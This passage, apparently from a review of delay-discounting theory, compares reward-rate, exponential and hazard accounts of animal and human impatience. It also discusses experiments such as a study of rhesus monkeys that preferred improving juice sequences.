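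Tannira and Bettencourt also apply the rule to retirement. They give workers with different levels of education the same discount rate, equal to the risk of dying at each age, but different wage curves. More educated workers retire later because their wages keep growing for longer, and the predicted retirement ages fall between 62 and 67. Workers in the model therefore appear to differ in patience even though they discount at the same rate. To get realistic ages, however, Tannira and Bettencourt had to set the risk of death at 65 to about 0.7% a year, below the roughly 1 to 1.6% in mortality tables.

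Rate maximisation fits the same rule. A chooser that earns nothing outside should stop waiting when the proportional growth rate of the reward falls to

1/(t + T_out)

This is also the rate at which the hyperbola 1/(1 + t/T_out) falls at time t. Tannira and Bettencourt put opportunity costs on the other side of the comparison, among the things that slow the growth of rewards. They also leave out the background activity that foraging animals return to after each choice, which reward-rate accounts start from. The framework can describe any of the explanations, so it is no help in choosing between them. It is useful for identifying what experimenters should vary separately: how fast the reward grows, how uncertain that growth is, and how likely the chooser is to lose the reward.

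### What each account predicts

The table compares the explanations in their simplest forms. The reward-rate column follows the predictions of Sutlief and colleagues for repeated choices. The exponential columns assume a fixed δ that reflects preference, not risk, and the hazard column assumes that the chooser considers only the next reward.

| Change | Reward rate | Exponential, next reward | Exponential, whole stream | Uncertain hazard |
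|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reward outside, same outside time | Less patient | No change | Less patient | No change |
| More outside time, no reward in it | More patient | No change | More patient | No change |
| Chooser learns that delayed rewards always arrive | Still discounts | Still discounts | Still discounts | Stops discounting |
| Larger reward | Discounted less, if there is outside reward | No change | Discounted less, if there is outside reward | No change |
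| Loss instead of gain | Discounted less, if outside reward is positive | No change | Discounted less, if outside reward is positive | No change |
| Same delay added to both options on every trial | Can switch to LL | No change | Can switch to LL, if δ is low enough | Can switch to LL |
| Same delay added on one trial only | No change | No change | No change | Can switch to LL |

Reward rate and the discounted stream predict nearly the same choices in every case, so none of these changes would distinguish them. An experimenter would have to find the exact point at which the chooser switches, or use trials of equal length. When trials are equal in length, a rate maximiser always takes the larger reward, but a stream discounter takes the smaller, sooner one if δ is high enough.

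Actually increasing the hazard is a poor test, because a rate maximiser also earns less from a reward that often fails to arrive. Removing the hazard is more informative, because if an animal has learned that its food always comes and still discounts, risk cannot be the whole explanation. In most laboratory tasks the food does always come, although the animal may not treat it as certain.

The hazard account could produce magnitude and sign effects if the risk depended on the outcome. For example, people might trust a bank more to collect a debt than to pay a prize. Researchers would then need to measure these beliefs, because otherwise they could choose whatever risks fitted the results.

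Varying outside time should clearly separate the explanations, but some experiments that did so found only a weak effect on choices between two offers. Reward rate could still explain the animals' preferences. Stevens and Stephens point out that animals judge long intervals less accurately than short ones. An animal can easily tell 3 seconds from 5, but if it includes 8 seconds between trials, it has to tell 11 from 13. It may make fewer mistakes by ignoring the extra time, and so earn a higher long-term rate with a short-term rule.

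Another possible test uses animals that can eat and forage at the same time. A spider can eat one insect while its web catches the next, so a long meal need not delay its search for food. Stevens and Stephens note that such an animal should not care how long it takes to exploit its food. The hazard account would still predict some impatience if another animal might steal the meal.

### Monkeys that prefer rewards to improve

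All of these explanations assume that a chooser adds up rewards, with or without discounting them first. In *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014) found preferences in three rhesus monkeys that are hard to explain this way. On each trial, a monkey received five squirts of juice, half a second apart, then chose whether to repeat that sequence or take a familiar one with five equal squirts. The researchers varied the size of the equal squirts to estimate how much the monkeys valued each sequence.

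Three of the sequences each contained 16 units of juice. The table shows their discounted values for a hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.4 per second, which is within the range fitted to rhesus monkeys' ordinary delay choices.

| Sequence | Total juice | Discounted value | Monkeys' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 16 | 13.3 | Lowest |
| 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 16 | 11.9 | Middle |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 16 | 10.6 | Highest |

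A discounter should prefer the falling sequence, but the monkeys liked it least. A rate maximiser should be indifferent, because the three sequences provide the same amount of juice in the same time. Even with a single 8-unit squirt, the monkeys preferred to get it at the end of the two seconds rather than at the beginning. A hyperbola would need a negative k to fit that choice.

Adding juice could also make a sequence less attractive. The monkeys preferred 2, 2, 2, 8 to 2, 2, 2, 8, 1, although the longer sequence contained 15 units instead of 14. They still preferred 2, 2, 2, 8 when it was followed by an empty half-second to match the duration of the longer sequence. Any account in which more reward is better, at any positive discount rate, predicts the opposite choice.

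The monkeys may have been comparing something like the average size of the squirts, with more weight on the later ones. A final squirt of 1 unit lowers the average from 3.5 to 3, but an empty half-second leaves the average unchanged unless the monkey counts it as a squirt. People have similar biases. They often prefer experiences that improve, and in some experiments they rated an unpleasant experience as less bad when it lasted longer but ended more mildly.

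Memory probably explains part of the result. The monkeys had just tasted the sequence they were judging, so the last squirts were freshest in their memory. When Blanchard and colleagues added a four-second wait before the choice, the monkeys began to favour sequences with one especially large squirt, which they had not done before. In an ordinary delay choice, the animal instead learns over many trials what each option brings.

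A preference for improving sequences therefore does not refute rate maximisation as an account of waiting for a single reward. It is a bigger problem for theories such as TIMERR, in which animals estimate their reward rate from recent experience. A fading memory that gave recent juice more weight could explain why the monkeys preferred rising sequences, but the extra squirt would still raise the estimate. To test whether memory is responsible, an experimenter could train monkeys to associate each sequence with a picture, then let them choose between the pictures without tasting either sequence first.
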